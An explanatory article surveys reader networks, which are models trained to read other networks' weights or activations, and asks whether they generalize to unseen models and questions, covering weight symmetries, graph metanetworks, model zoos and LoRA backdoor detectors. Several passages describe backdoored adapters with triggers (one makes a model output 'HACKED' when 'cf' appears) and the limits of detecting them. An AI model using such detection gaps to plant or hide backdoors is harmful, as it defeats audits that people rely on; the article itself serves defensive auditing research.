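# Can Networks Trained to Read Other Networks Generalize to Unseen Models and Questions?

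## What a reader network is and what "unseen" can mean

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, a program runs the network on examples, measures the error of its outputs, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Because nobody picks the individual weights, even the people who trained a network usually cannot tell from its weights what it has learned. A *reader network*, also called a meta-model or metanetwork, is a second network trained to help work this out. It takes the weights or internal signals of the network under study, called the *target network*, and outputs a category, a number, or an answer in English about it, or sometimes an edited set of weights.

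One hope is that people could use reader networks to check unfamiliar models for anything hidden. The models most worth auditing are ones that did not exist when the reader was trained, and the most worrying question may be one that its makers never thought to include in the training data. For auditing, a reader's accuracy on familiar networks and questions therefore matters less than its accuracy on ones unlike those it was trained on.

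### Weights, activations and adapters

Most networks consist of layers. A layer multiplies a vector of numbers by a matrix of weights, applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the result on. The weights stay fixed once training ends, but the intermediate vectors, called *activations*, change with every input. A *weight reader* takes the target network's weights as input, while an *activation reader* takes the activations that the target computes on a particular text.

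A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that someone has planted in a network and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) argue in *Weight Oracles* that methods that read activations will struggle to find a backdoor unless the auditor already knows the trigger, whereas weights can be inspected without any input. But a large model has billions of weights, and a single activation vector is much easier for a reader to process.

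Current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a vector at each token position. Each layer adds its output to this vector, which is called the *residual stream*. Activation readers for language models usually take their input from the residual stream at a middle layer.

*Fine-tuning* means training a network further on new data, for instance to make a general model better at medical questions. Changing every weight of a large model takes a lot of compute and memory, so many people use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original matrix W and learns an update BA, the product of two thin matrices, so that the network computes with W + BA. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and an inner dimension of 16, B and A together hold about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. A *LoRA adapter* is a file of such B and A matrices.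 Users share adapters through public repositories, where an attacker can upload a malicious one. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an adapter that makes a model output "HACKED" whenever the token "cf" appears.

### How a reader gets from input to answer

Training a reader requires examples with known answers. For a weight reader, researchers typically train a collection of target networks, called a *model zoo*, and record some fact about each one. In *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020) trained about 120,000 small image classifiers of 4,970 weights each, on four image datasets and with randomly chosen training settings. They measured each classifier's accuracy on test images and used it as the label for training predictors, which estimated accuracy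 from the weights alone or from summary statistics such as each layer's mean, variance and percentiles.

An *activation oracle* is a language model fine-tuned to answer natural-language questions about activations inserted into its input. It has the same three parts, but its input includes a question. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, run the target on a text, say a film review, and save the residual-stream vectors. They then write a prompt for the oracle that contains a layer number, one placeholder token per saved vector, and a question such as whether the sentiment is positive. At an early layer of the oracle, they rescale each saved vector v to the length of h, the vector at its placeholder, and add it to h. The label comes from the text, since the researchers know which review produced the vectors. The oracle starts as a copy of the target and is fine-tuned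 through a LoRA adapter.

Kabra and colleagues do something similar with weights. They cut each weight matrix of a tiny transformer into rows and map each row to a vector of the size that a 3-billion-parameter language model takes as input. They tag each vector with the matrix it came from and append a question in English. The language model outputs a short answer from a fixed vocabulary.

Some readers need no labels. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced the *natural language autoencoder* (NLA), a pair of language models trained together. One describes an activation in words, the other rebuilds the activation from that description, and the training signal is how close the rebuilt activation is to the original. A *hypernetwork* is a network that outputs another network's weights or an update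 to them.

An ordinary *probe* is a small classifier that researchers fit to activations for one purpose, such as telling true statements from false ones. It has a fixed set of possible answers, and each new question needs a new probe and new labelled data. Researchers can also analyse a network by hand, tracing which components produce a behaviour and intervening on them to test the account. This explains the mechanism but takes much more work. Karvonen and colleagues concede that their oracles give up this kind of understanding for a convenient question-and-answer interface.

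Reader networks are trained to read weights, unlike a general-purpose language model that is simply given a list of them. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026) makes this distinction between "learned operators" and untrained general models. Work on an untrained model shows that a correct answer can come from something other than the weights. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of a small classifier as plain text, and it correctly named the training data as CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with 90% confidence. Ahmed then scrambled the values within each array, which destroyed the network's ability to classify. Claude's best guess was still CIFAR-10, at 45%. The network's input size and ten outputs suggest CIFAR-10 regardless of the weight values.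 A trained reader can learn the same sort of shortcut from its training set, and a test on similar networks would not expose it.

### Origins

The idea of a reader network began as an attack. In *Hacking Smart Machines with Smarter Ones*, Ateniese, Felici and colleagues (2013) tested whether a company that sells a trained classifier gives away trade secrets about its training data. They trained many classifiers on datasets with and without some property, then trained a "meta-classifier" to tell the two groups apart from their parameters. This let them infer the accents of the speakers in a speech recognizer's training data. Their targets were hidden Markov models and support vector machines, older kinds of classifier. Ganju (2018), in *Inferring properties of neural networks with intelligent designs*, extended the attack to deep neural networks and found that it worked best when the meta-classifier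 received the weights as a group of unordered sets. In 2020, researchers began to read weights to understand networks rather than to extract secrets. Unterthiner and colleagues built accuracy predictors, and Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2020), in *Classifying the classifier*, recovered training settings such as the dataset and the optimizer. Work on weights has since grown into a field, which Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Weight Space Learning*, describe as scattered, with different names for similar ideas. Work on activations started later. Costarelli, Allen and Field (2024), in *Meta-Models*, fine-tuned one language model to answer yes-or-no questions about another's activations, and a parallel project called LatentQA trained models to answer open-ended ones. Activation oracles followed in 2025, NLAs in May 2026, and Kabra and colleagues' language model for reading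 weights in October 2026.

### New networks and new questions

A claim that a reader works on "unseen" cases can refer to the network or to the question, and these are separate axes.

The smallest step on the network axis is a new random seed, which changes the starting weights and the order of examples but keeps the architecture, data and settings the same. This step can be so small that the test is nearly useless. Unterthiner and colleagues found that in an earlier collection with three seeds per setting, the quantity to be predicted varied about a hundred times less between seeds than across the whole collection. A predictor that had memorized one network could therefore do well on test networks that differed from it only in seed, so their own collection has one seed per setting.

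A larger step is a network trained on a new dataset. Unterthiner and colleagues ask, for example, whether a predictor fitted to CIFAR-10 networks can judge networks trained on photographs of house numbers. The comparable step is a new fine-tune for language models and a new attack for backdoor detectors. The largest step is a new architecture or model family, where the matrices may have different shapes and a reader built for one shape may not accept the input.

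These steps vary in size. One fine-tune may briefly adjust a model's conversational tone, while another may train it on trillions of tokens of computer code. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) measures the size of the change directly, as an "activation shift". This is the squared difference between the original and fine-tuned models' activations on the same token of the same prompt, divided by the typical spread of the original model's activations across neutral prompts. A shift of 0 means that fine-tuning left the activation unchanged, and a shift of 1 means that it moved the activation about as far as a change of prompt would. Few studies report such a number, so it is hard to tell whether two tests on "a new fine-tune" were equally demanding.

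An unseen question can differ from the training questions in three ways, from the smallest change to the largest. It can be a rewording of a familiar question. A reader trained on "Is this sentiment positive?" should also be able to answer "Did the reviewer like the film?" It can also cover a new subject in a familiar format. Costarelli and colleagues trained their reader on yes-or-no questions about sentiment, emotion and language, then asked it whether the target was lying. Finally, it can require a different kind of information. Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on questions about a text or its context, then asked for a secret word that had been fine-tuned into the target's weights and appeared nowhere in the text.

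That last test changes both the question and the network, since the oracles had not trained on activations from fine-tuned models either. Success on such a test is impressive, but failure is hard to interpret because either change could have caused it. Many readers cannot be tested on new questions at all. For example, a classifier with a single output for "backdoored" can answer only that question, however well it works on new networks.

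Researchers also distinguish a *held-out test*, which uses new examples from the same source as the training examples, from an *out-of-distribution test*, which uses examples that differ in kind. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues run a held-out test, because their detector never trained on the test adapters, but these come from the same datasets and carry the same two types of trigger as the training adapters. In *Z-PEFT*, Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026) set a stricter condition for backdoor detectors. They treat each combination of base model, adapter type, data and attack as a separate task, and require at least one test task that is absent from training.

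Papers differ in what they count as unseen, so it helps to check what changed between training and testing. Costarelli and colleagues, for example, report generalization "across model families", meaning that a reader built on Microsoft's phi-2 can interpret Meta's Llama 3.1. But the reader had been trained on activations from that same Llama model, so its target was not new. Karvonen and colleagues count seven classification datasets among their out-of-distribution tests. These datasets cover new subjects but use a yes-or-no format that the reader was trained on.

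### Why one count of examples is not enough

A large training set may contain very little variety on the axis that a test examines. The readers below differ enormously in this respect.

| Reader | Training examples | Distinct target networks | Distinct questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle (Karvonen and colleagues) | about 1 million | 1 | many, from three families of task |
| Weight-reading language model (Kabra and colleagues) | about 460,000 | about 4,400 | 17 types |
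| LoRA backdoor classifier (Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues) | 500 | 500 adapters, all for one base model | 1 |
| LoRA backdoor classifier (Pitzalis and colleagues) | drawn from a library of 13,300 | as many adapters, for several base models | 1 |

The figure of 460,000 is the number of training steps (29,000) times the batch size (16). A million examples expose an activation oracle to many texts and a fair number of questions, but to only one network. Its training doesn't reward it for ignoring that network's peculiarities. If it still works on a fine-tuned version, that is probably because the two models' activations are similar, which gives little reason to expect it to work on an unrelated model. The backdoor classifiers, by contrast, are trained on many networks but only one question.

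The number of networks in a dataset can overstate how varied they are. Eilertsen and colleagues released 320,000 sets of weights, but these are snapshots from 16,000 training runs, and the 20 snapshots from each run share an architecture, a dataset and a starting point. In the benchmark of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, the 100 poisoned training adapters for each model family contain only two types of trigger, a rare token and an ordinary-looking phrase. The sample is 100 for judging whether the detector will catch the next adapter made in the same way, but closer to two for judging whether it will catch a type of trigger that nobody has tried on it.

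### Two scores

*AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. With 50 backdoored and 50 clean networks, there are 2,500 pairs of one backdoored and one clean network, and a detector that scores the backdoored network higher in 2,000 of them has an AUROC of 0.8. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A value clearly below 0.5 means that the score carries information but tends to rank clean networks above backdoored ones.

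AUROC is convenient for comparing detectors because it doesn't require choosing how high a score must be to raise an alarm, but anyone who uses a detector has to choose that threshold. Even with an AUROC of 0.93 on one type of backdoor, Kabra and colleagues' reader flags 20% of clean networks at the threshold where it catches 94% of backdoored ones. If 10 networks in 1,000 had a backdoor, that would mean about 9 correct alarms and 198 false ones.

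*Fraction of variance explained* (FVE) measures reconstructions, and so applies to NLAs. It compares the error of the rebuilt activation with the error of a trivial method that always outputs the average activation:

FVE = 1 − (mean squared error of the reconstruction) / (mean squared error of always guessing the average)

If guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the reconstruction gives 3, the FVE is 0.7. The NLAs of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reach 0.6 to 0.8. Unterthiner and colleagues report an R² score for their accuracy predictors, which has the same form as FVE but uses accuracies instead of activations.

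A high FVE shows that the words carry enough information for the second model to rebuild the vector, but not that the words are true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that nothing in the reconstruction objective requires the description to be related in meaning to the activation's content. They rely on the two models' initialization and a training penalty to keep the text readable. The score also depends on which model's average goes into the formula. When Blasi Núñez and colleagues apply an NLA to fine-tuned versions of its original model, they keep the original model's variance in the denominator, so any drop in FVE reflects a larger reconstruction error.

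## Theory: what weight symmetries require of a reader

A *weight symmetry* is a change to a network's weights that leaves its input-output function unchanged, so two networks can have different weights and still compute the same function. A weight reader that treats them as different may fail on a new target because of how the target's weights are arranged, even if the target does nothing unusual. Researchers have catalogued many of these symmetries and designed readers whose answers don't depend on them. These designs remove one obstacle to reading new networks, but others remain.

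### The main symmetries

Consider a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = W₂σ(W₁x), where σ is the nonlinear function. Each entry of W₁x belongs to one hidden unit, or neuron, and the order of the neurons is arbitrary. To see this, take a permutation matrix P, which reorders the entries of a vector, and replace W₁ with PW₁ and W₂ with W₂Pᵀ. Since σ acts on each entry separately, σ(PW₁x) = Pσ(W₁x), and since Pᵀ undoes P,

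W₂Pᵀσ(PW₁x) = W₂PᵀPσ(W₁x) = W₂σ(W₁x)

In *Equivariant Architectures for Learning in Deep Weight Spaces* (2023), Navon, Shamsian and colleagues trace this observation to Robert Hecht-Nielsen in 1990. A hidden layer of 32 neurons can be ordered in 32! ways, about 2.6 × 10³⁵, and in a deeper network each hidden layer can be reordered independently.

Many networks use the ReLU function, relu(z) = max(0, z), as their σ. For any positive number c, relu(cz) = c·relu(z), so multiplying all the weights into a neuron by c and dividing all the weights out of it by c leaves the network's output unchanged. In matrix form, W₁ becomes DW₁ and W₂ becomes W₂D⁻¹, where D is a diagonal matrix of positive numbers. Other functions have fewer symmetries of this kind, such as tanh, where only a change of sign works, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z).

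Transformers have a further kind of freedom in attention, the operation that moves information between token positions. Each attention head compares positions using a query matrix W_Q and a key matrix W_K, which affect the result only through the product W_QW_Kᵀ. For any invertible matrix G, replacing W_Q with W_QG and W_K with W_K(G⁻¹)ᵀ gives

(W_QG)(G⁻¹W_Kᵀ) = W_QW_Kᵀ

so the head behaves as before. (Many current language models rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on position before comparing them, and then only matrices G that commute with those rotations qualify.) Wolanowsky, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models*, work out the symmetries of a whole language model. The value and output matrices of each head have the same freedom as the query and key matrices, and the heads within a layer can trade places. The coordinates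 of the residual stream can also change order, but only if every layer uses the same new order, because all layers add to the same vector.

A LoRA adapter has this freedom too, since BA = (BM)(M⁻¹A) for any invertible M of the right size. With an inner dimension of 16, M has 256 entries, and almost any values for them work. Two adapter files can therefore apply exactly the same update without having a single number in common.

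### A worked example

The network f(x) = 3·relu(2x) − relu(x) has two hidden neurons, with input weights 2 and 1 and output weights 3 and −1. Suppose that we swap the neurons and then rescale 3·relu(2x) to 1.5·relu(4x). A linear reader takes the flattened list of weights, multiplies each by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results. With coefficients of 1, 2, 3 and 4, it gives a different answer each time:

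| Network | Flattened weights | Linear reader | Sum of input weight × output weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3·relu(2x) − relu(x) | 2, 1, 3, −1 | 9 | 5 |
| −relu(x) + 3·relu(2x) | 1, 2, −1, 3 | 14 | 5 |
| −relu(x) + 1.5·relu(4x) | 1, 4, −1, 1.5 | 12 | 5 |

The last column shows the sum, over the neurons, of input weight times output weight. In the third row, this is 1 × (−1) + 4 × 1.5 = 5. The sum is the slope of the function for positive x, and it is *invariant*, meaning that it is the same for all three versions. If a reader outputs something for each weight, such as a proposed edit, it should instead be *equivariant*, meaning that its output changes to match the change in the weights. When the neurons swap places, the edits should swap too.

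Some questions about a network can't be answered from its function alone. One example is the sum of its squared weights, which is 15 in the first two rows and 20.25 in the third. Dayan, Eitan and Maron (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Permutation-Equivariant Weight-Space Networks*, use the size of the weights as an example of a quantity that doesn't depend on neuron order but isn't determined by the function. This matters for auditing because training may leave traces in the weights that are hard to find in a network's behaviour, and a reader that ignores all rescaling would miss any trace that rescaling can erase.

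Both neurons in the example switch on at x = 0, so the network computes 5·relu(x), which needs only one neuron. Neither swapping nor rescaling can produce this equivalence. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) notes that some symmetries depend on the particular values of the weights. A reader that respects every symmetry its designers listed can therefore still give different answers for two networks that compute the same function.

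### Ways to build the symmetries in

The easiest approach is augmentation, which trains the reader on randomly permuted copies of each network, all with the same label, in the hope that it learns to ignore the order of the neurons. This works with any reader, but no training set can contain more than a tiny fraction of 10³⁵ orderings. Shamsian and colleagues developed a more elaborate version, which Han and colleagues describe in their survey. It creates new training examples by averaging the weights of two networks in some proportion, usually after matching up their neurons.

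Another approach is to convert every network to a standard form before reading it. In the worked example, rescaling each neuron so that its input weight is 1 and then sorting by output weight turns all three rows of the table into −relu(x) + 6·relu(x). For larger networks, Dayan and colleagues sort each layer's neurons by bias, the constant that a neuron adds to its input. One can also pick a reference network and search for the neuron ordering that best matches it, but this search is difficult for large networks. *Equivariant Deep Weight Space Alignment* (2023) trains a network to take two sets of weights and output the permutations that align them.

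The singular value decomposition of the product BA gives LoRA adapters a standard form that does not depend on the choice of M. It writes BA as a sum of pieces, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength, called a singular value. *W2T* (2026) uses this decomposition and shows that it leaves only small ambiguities. Both directions of a piece can flip sign together, and pieces of exactly equal strength can mix. The method resolves these with a fixed rule.

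Navon and colleagues instead build the symmetry into the reader's layers. Take the d biases of one hidden layer. An ordinary linear layer that maps them to d new numbers has d² adjustable weights, but most settings of those weights treat some neurons differently from others. If reordering the inputs must reorder the outputs in the same way, the only linear maps left have the form

new bᵢ = a₁bᵢ + a₂(b₁ + b₂ + … + b_d)

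with just two adjustable numbers, a₁ and a₂. Weight matrices get similar rules. The new value of a weight can depend on its old value, on sums over its row, its column and the whole matrix, and on sums over the matrices of other layers. Navon and colleagues prove that their list of such rules is complete. A reader stacks several of these layers with nonlinear functions in between, and adds up the results at the end if it needs an invariant answer. *Permutation Equivariant Neural Functionals* (2023) derives an equivalent layer and extends the idea to convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition. However, the rules refer to particular layers of the target, so a reader of this kind accepts only one architecture.

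Graph metanetworks avoid that restriction. *Graph Metanetworks for Processing Diverse Neural Architectures* (Lim, Maron and colleagues, 2023) turns the target into a graph with a node for each neuron and an edge for each weight. The reader keeps a vector at every node and updates it in rounds. In each round, a small network computes a message for every edge, using the edge's weight and the vectors at its ends. Each node then adds up its incoming messages and uses the total to update its vector. The total doesn't depend on the order of the messages, so renaming the neurons makes no difference. Because the same small networks work at every node and edge, the reader accepts targets of any width or depth. A residual connection, which lets information skip a layer, becomes an edge with no trainable weight. *Graph Neural Networks for Learning Equivariant Representations of Neural Networks* (2024)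 developed a similar method and tested it on fully connected and convolutional networks, but described its graph for transformers only in theory.

These early graphs didn't handle attention correctly. Wolanowsky and colleagues add a node for each head to group its neurons, and edges that force all layers to use the same order of the residual stream. They also put the product W_QW_Kᵀ on the edges instead of the two matrices, so that G cancels. In a model with a residual stream of 4,096 numbers and heads of size 128, each head's product has 16.8 million entries, compared with about 1 million in the two matrices together. They therefore also offer a smaller graph that respects only permutations.

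Handling rescaling requires a change to the messages. In *Scale Equivariant Graph Metanetworks* (2024), scaling a neuron's weights scales every message it receives by the same factor. The method does this by separating a vector's direction from its length. As *Symmetry-Aware Fully-Amortized Optimization with Scale Equivariant Graph Metanetworks* (2025) explains, dividing a vector x by its length gives the same result for x and for 2x, so the output of any network applied to x/|x| is invariant to scale. Multiplying that output by a linear function of x makes the result scale with x.

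A reader can also compute a few invariant features and discard everything else. The layer statistics that Unterthiner and colleagues used, such as means and percentiles, don't depend on neuron order, though rescaling does change them. For adapters, *Learning on LoRAs* (2024) considers the singular values of BA, which some backdoor detectors also use. These are invariant to M, but they give only the update's strength in each direction, not the directions themselves, so two adapters with entirely different effects could have identical singular values. Multiplying out BA keeps all the information but makes the input much larger.

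The last approach, probing, feeds a set of inputs through the target and reads the outputs instead of looking at the weights directly. Training adjusts those inputs along with the rest of the reader to make the outputs as informative as possible. Probing is invariant to every symmetry, including any that nobody has identified, because equivalent networks give the same outputs. In the worked example, the inputs 1 and −1 are enough to determine the whole function. But Ma, Dayan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Transferable Graph Metanetworks* that probing can miss anything its inputs don't bring out. A backdoor with an unknown trigger is one example.

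### How much the symmetries matter in practice

Navon and colleagues compared several of these approaches on networks that each store one picture of a handwritten digit. Such a network takes a pixel's coordinates as input and outputs its brightness. The reader was trained to classify the digit from the weights, a task where chance accuracy is about 10%. An ordinary network on the flattened weights scored 17.6%. Adding permuted copies to the training data raised this to 29.3%, and aligning the neurons beforehand raised it to 59.0%. A network with equivariant layers scored 85.7%.

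A further experiment suggests that separate training runs also differ in ways that reordering neurons can't undo. The same researchers trained up to ten networks for each picture of clothing, each from a different random start. The equivariant reader's accuracy rose from 67.1% with one network per picture to 75.1% with ten. If the ten had differed only in the order of their neurons, the extra copies would not have helped, because this reader treats reordered networks as identical.

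Those tests all used held-out networks of a single architecture. Lim and colleagues also ran an out-of-distribution test on about 30,000 image classifiers of several types. They trained readers to predict the accuracy of narrow networks and tested them on wider ones. Their graph reader's R² was 0.975 when training and test networks came from the same mix, and 0.768 on the wider networks. The R² of Eilertsen and colleagues' reader, which is based on flattened weights, fell from 0.957 to −0.134, which is worse than always guessing the average.

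In 2026, Wolanowsky and colleagues extended these comparisons to very small language models. They trained models of 90,000 to 150,000 weights on different mixtures of Shakespeare, children's stories and Wikipedia, and had readers estimate the proportions. They measured error with the KL divergence, which is 0 for a perfect estimate. A flattened reader had an error of 0.264, and augmentation didn't help (0.272). The older graph construction lowered the error to 0.170 and the new one to 0.124. For detecting whether a somewhat larger model had been fine-tuned, the AUROC was 0.62 for the flattened reader, 0.94 for the older graph and 0.96 for the new one. Most of the gain came from using a graph at all, and representing attention properly added less.

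On bigger targets, simple layer statistics can beat an ordinary graph reader. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis, 2026) compared the two at predicting the accuracy of vision transformers with 2 to 48 million weights, testing on architectures absent from training. Layer statistics scored 0.795 and the graph reader 0.577 on Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and around 0 for a random one. Layer statistics also did far better on two of three types of backdoor, where the graph reader was close to guessing. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues suggest that simple statistics are less prone to overfitting when there are few networks to train on. Graph readers also use a lot of memory. For vision transformers of about 21 million weights, one with more than one round of messages didn't fit on a 64-gigabyte processor.

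Their own solution runs one low-compute round over individual weights, then pools each layer's neurons into a single node and runs the remaining rounds on this much smaller graph. For the 21-million-weight transformers, pooling reduces about 19.8 million edges to 123. The best version scored 0.863 on the unseen architectures. All of these readers except the flattened ones ignore neuron order, yet their results range from near-guessing to near-perfect. Respecting permutations clearly helps a reader learn from limited data, but it doesn't ensure good results.

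### What the theorems guarantee

An invariance theorem guarantees that a reader will give the same answer for equivalent weights. This guarantee is weak by itself, since a reader that labels every network "clean" satisfies it. A useful reader must also be able to distinguish networks that are not equivalent. Wolanowsky and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, two language models produce the same graph (apart from node names) only if one of the symmetries they list turns one model into the other. The graph therefore loses only the information that distinguishes symmetric versions of a model, although a particular reader might not use everything that remains.

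Theorems on expressive power describe what a reader could compute if its weights were set ideally. Navon and colleagues show that their equivariant readers can approximately simulate the target on any input. Dayan and colleagues build on this to prove a much broader result for fully connected targets. With suitable weights, a reader can approximate any continuous property of the function a target computes, such as its accuracy on a fixed set of images under a smooth measure. The approximation can be arbitrarily close over any bounded, closed set of target weights. Roughly, they argue that a reader that can simulate its targets can distinguish any two that behave differently, and then apply a general theorem that turns this ability into approximation. They also prove that the main permutation-equivariant designs are equally expressive, except for one attention-based design that matches the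 others only under an extra condition.

For properties that depend on the weights as well as the function, the result again requires that no two neurons in a layer have the same bias. Dayan and colleagues construct two networks with tied biases that no reader of this type can distinguish, even though the networks differ in the rank of one weight matrix. With distinct biases, the reader can sort the neurons into a standard order, which removes the problem. Ties are very unlikely in ordinary training, but storing weights at low precision makes them more common.

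A reader that edits a network and outputs one of the same size can't produce a function too complicated for that size. Zooming out of a stored picture, for instance, requires adding new scenery. When Dayan and colleagues let a graph reader output eight networks and averaged them, its error on a standard image-editing task fell by almost half. Tran, Guérand and Nguyen (2026) argue in *Quasi-Equivariant Metanetworks* that strict equivariance is too rigid, and propose a looser condition that still respects which networks compute the same function.

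These theorems show that a good setting of the reader exists, but not that a trained reader will be correct on a new distribution of functions. Training has to find a setting from a finite set of examples, and many settings fit the same examples. Suppose we train a reader to report the slope of networks like the one in the worked example, and every training network has a slope between 0 and 10. One possible reader outputs the sum of products. Another outputs the same sum but caps it at 10. Both are invariant and continuous, and both are perfect on the training data and on any held-out test from the same source. If the next network has a slope of 12, the capped reader is wrong, but symmetry gives no reason to prefer the other one.

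Ma and colleagues study a realistic case of this problem, in which readers are trained on narrow networks and tested on wide ones. A graph reader accepts networks of any width, but its design doesn't constrain its output at widths absent from training. They begin with another equivalence. Replacing 3·relu(2x) with two copies of 1.5·relu(2x) adds a neuron without changing the function, yet it changes any total the reader takes over neurons. Their modified reader uses averages instead of totals and rescales each weight by the width of the layer that feeds it, so duplicating every neuron in a layer has no effect. A stricter version lets weights enter only through matrix multiplication. This makes the reader continuous, so wide and narrow networks with nearly the same function get nearly the same answer.

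Both changes improved results on wider networks in every task that Ma and colleagues tried, but the results also depended on how the wide networks had been trained. The best came with the maximal-update parameterization (μP), a rule for adjusting initial weights and learning rates to a network's width so that training proceeds similarly at every size. With μP, the stricter reader's score stayed almost flat up to 42 times the training width, while with PyTorch's default settings it declined. Their proof covers fully connected targets, but not deeper networks, and assumes that the wide networks follow μP. They argue that some such assumption is unavoidable, because if wide networks are trained in a way unrelated to narrow ones, nothing a reader learns from the narrow ones can carry over, whatever its architecture.

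A designer can build in everything known about which weights are equivalent, but in general, whether the reader works on new networks seems to depend also on how those networks resemble the ones it was trained on, which is an empirical question. More training data would not always solve the problem, because under cryptographic assumptions no efficient reader can find certain planted backdoors.

### Why fine-tunes share a basis and unrelated models need not

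Most weight symmetries don't affect activation readers. Reordering a transformer's hidden neurons or changing G inside an attention head leaves the residual stream unchanged. But reordering the residual stream itself does affect these readers. If we multiply every matrix that adds to the stream by a permutation P, apply the inverse of P to every matrix that takes input from it, and adjust the normalization layers to match, the model's output stays the same, but each residual vector h, written as a row, becomes hP. In models whose normalization step depends only on a vector's length, any rotation can replace P once we absorb the scale factors into the neighbouring matrices.

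Ordinary training does not favour one order of the coordinates over another. Two language models that start from different random weights therefore need not share a *basis*, the set of directions that gives the coordinates their meaning. For example, they may represent positive sentiment along different directions, even if they have the same architecture and training data. They may also differ in what they represent, and no reordering or rotation can remove that difference.

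A fine-tune starts from its parent's weights and usually changes them only a little. Swapping two coordinates of the residual stream would require large, coordinated changes to every layer, and these would not reduce the training loss, so the basis should stay roughly the same. A linear probe multiplies an activation h by a fixed vector r to get a score r·h. If fine-tuning changes the activation to h + δ, the score changes by r·δ, which is at most the length of r times the length of δ, so a small shift in the activation has only a small effect on the score. For an unrelated model, the score becomes something like r·(hP), where P is the change of basis between the models, and this may have no relation to r·h.

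The clearest support comes from the weights of image models, not from activations or language models. In *Learning on Model Weights using Tree Experts*, Horwitz, Cavia and colleagues (2024) trained two groups of 500 image classifiers, each on 25 classes chosen at random from the same 50. In the first group, every classifier started from the same network, which had been trained for a single pass over other data. In the second, each started from its own random weights. They then used a linear reader to predict which classes each classifier had learned. Its accuracy was 0.844 for the first group and 0.502 for the second, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The same kind of reader failed in the worked example. It succeeds on the first group because the shared starting network fixes the order of the neurons, so a given position in the list of weights means roughly the same thing in every classifier.

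Horwitz and colleagues found that adding networks from other families made the reader worse. When trained on 350 networks from one family, it scored 0.844 on that family. When they added networks from three other families, for 1,400 in total, the score dropped to 0.724. They recommend a separate reader for each family. This may be practical, since they estimate that 20 families account for half of the roughly 250,000 public models they analysed.

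Adapters for a single base model benefit in the same way. The frozen weights fix the basis in which BA acts, so the main remaining freedom is the choice of M, and multiplying out BA or using its singular value decomposition removes this freedom. A detector trained on adapters for one base model has a much easier task than a reader of arbitrary networks, and its success is weak evidence that it would work on adapters for another base model.

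By this argument, an activation reader trained on one language model should work on fine-tunes of that model, but less well the further fine-tuning moves the activations. We shouldn't expect it to beat guessing on an independently trained model unless it was also trained on that model or someone fits a map between the two models' bases. Such a map can be estimated by running the same texts through both models, but how well it works depends on how much the models differ in ways other than their choice of coordinates.

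## Experiments on large collections of small trained networks

Most of the early evidence on whether readers work on new networks comes from model zoos, which are large collections of trained networks. The builder of a zoo has to train every network in it, so the networks are usually tiny, and the question is usually one the builder can answer automatically, such as how accurate each network is.

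### How to build a zoo, and why its networks are easy to tell apart

To build a zoo, researchers fix an architecture, draw training settings at random from chosen ranges, train a network with each draw, and save its weights, settings, and test accuracy. Unterthiner and colleagues made 30,000 draws for each of four image datasets. They varied the optimizer (the rule that turns errors into weight changes), the learning rate, the initial weights, the nonlinear function, the share of the training data used, and two methods of preventing overfitting. Every network has three convolutional layers of 16 filters and a final layer. The best network trained on a greyscale version of CIFAR-10 reached 56% accuracy, far below what larger networks could do at the time.

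Many networks in the zoo learn nothing. On CIFAR-10, the most common accuracy is about 10%, which is what guessing would give. Among the networks trained with two of the optimizers, Unterthiner and colleagues could separate failures from successes perfectly by the largest bias in the final layer, which was below 0.1 in every failure and above 0.1 in every success. All biases start at 0, so a small maximum probably means that the final layer barely learned. A predictor given only the seven training settings, and no weights, also did well, with an R² of 0.92 to 0.94. A high score on a held-out test from such a zoo may therefore show only that the reader can spot failed runs and recognize training settings.

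The choice of random seeds can create another shortcut, even with only one seed per setting. Schürholt, Kostadinov and Borth (2021), in *Hyper-Representations*, note that if all the networks share the same seed, those with the same initialization method and nonlinear function form clusters in weight space. On Unterthiner and colleagues' zoos, which use a shared seed, a linear classifier identified the initialization method from raw weights with 91% to 96% accuracy. When Schürholt and colleagues trained comparable zoos with random seeds, the clusters dispersed and raw weights became much less useful for this task. A zoo with varied settings and random seeds was the hardest to read, and is probably the closest to a collection of networks from unrelated sources.

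### Predicting accuracy

Unterthiner and colleagues trained predictors on half of each zoo and tested them on the other half. The inputs included the full list of 4,970 weights and a set of 56 summary statistics, seven each for the weights and the biases of each of the four layers. The best predictor overall was a gradient-boosted tree model, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. It did better with the statistics than with all the weights on all four datasets, with an R² of 0.984 to 0.993 compared with 0.970 to 0.989. The researchers suggest that 56 inputs require fewer training examples than 4,970, and that the predictors can't easily compute percentiles from the raw weights because this requires sorting.

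Even the predictor that received every weight made little use of how the weights were arranged. Shuffling the weights within a convolutional layer changed the predictor's accuracy estimates by less than 0.05 on average. It seems to have relied mainly on which values a layer contained, which the statistics also summarize.

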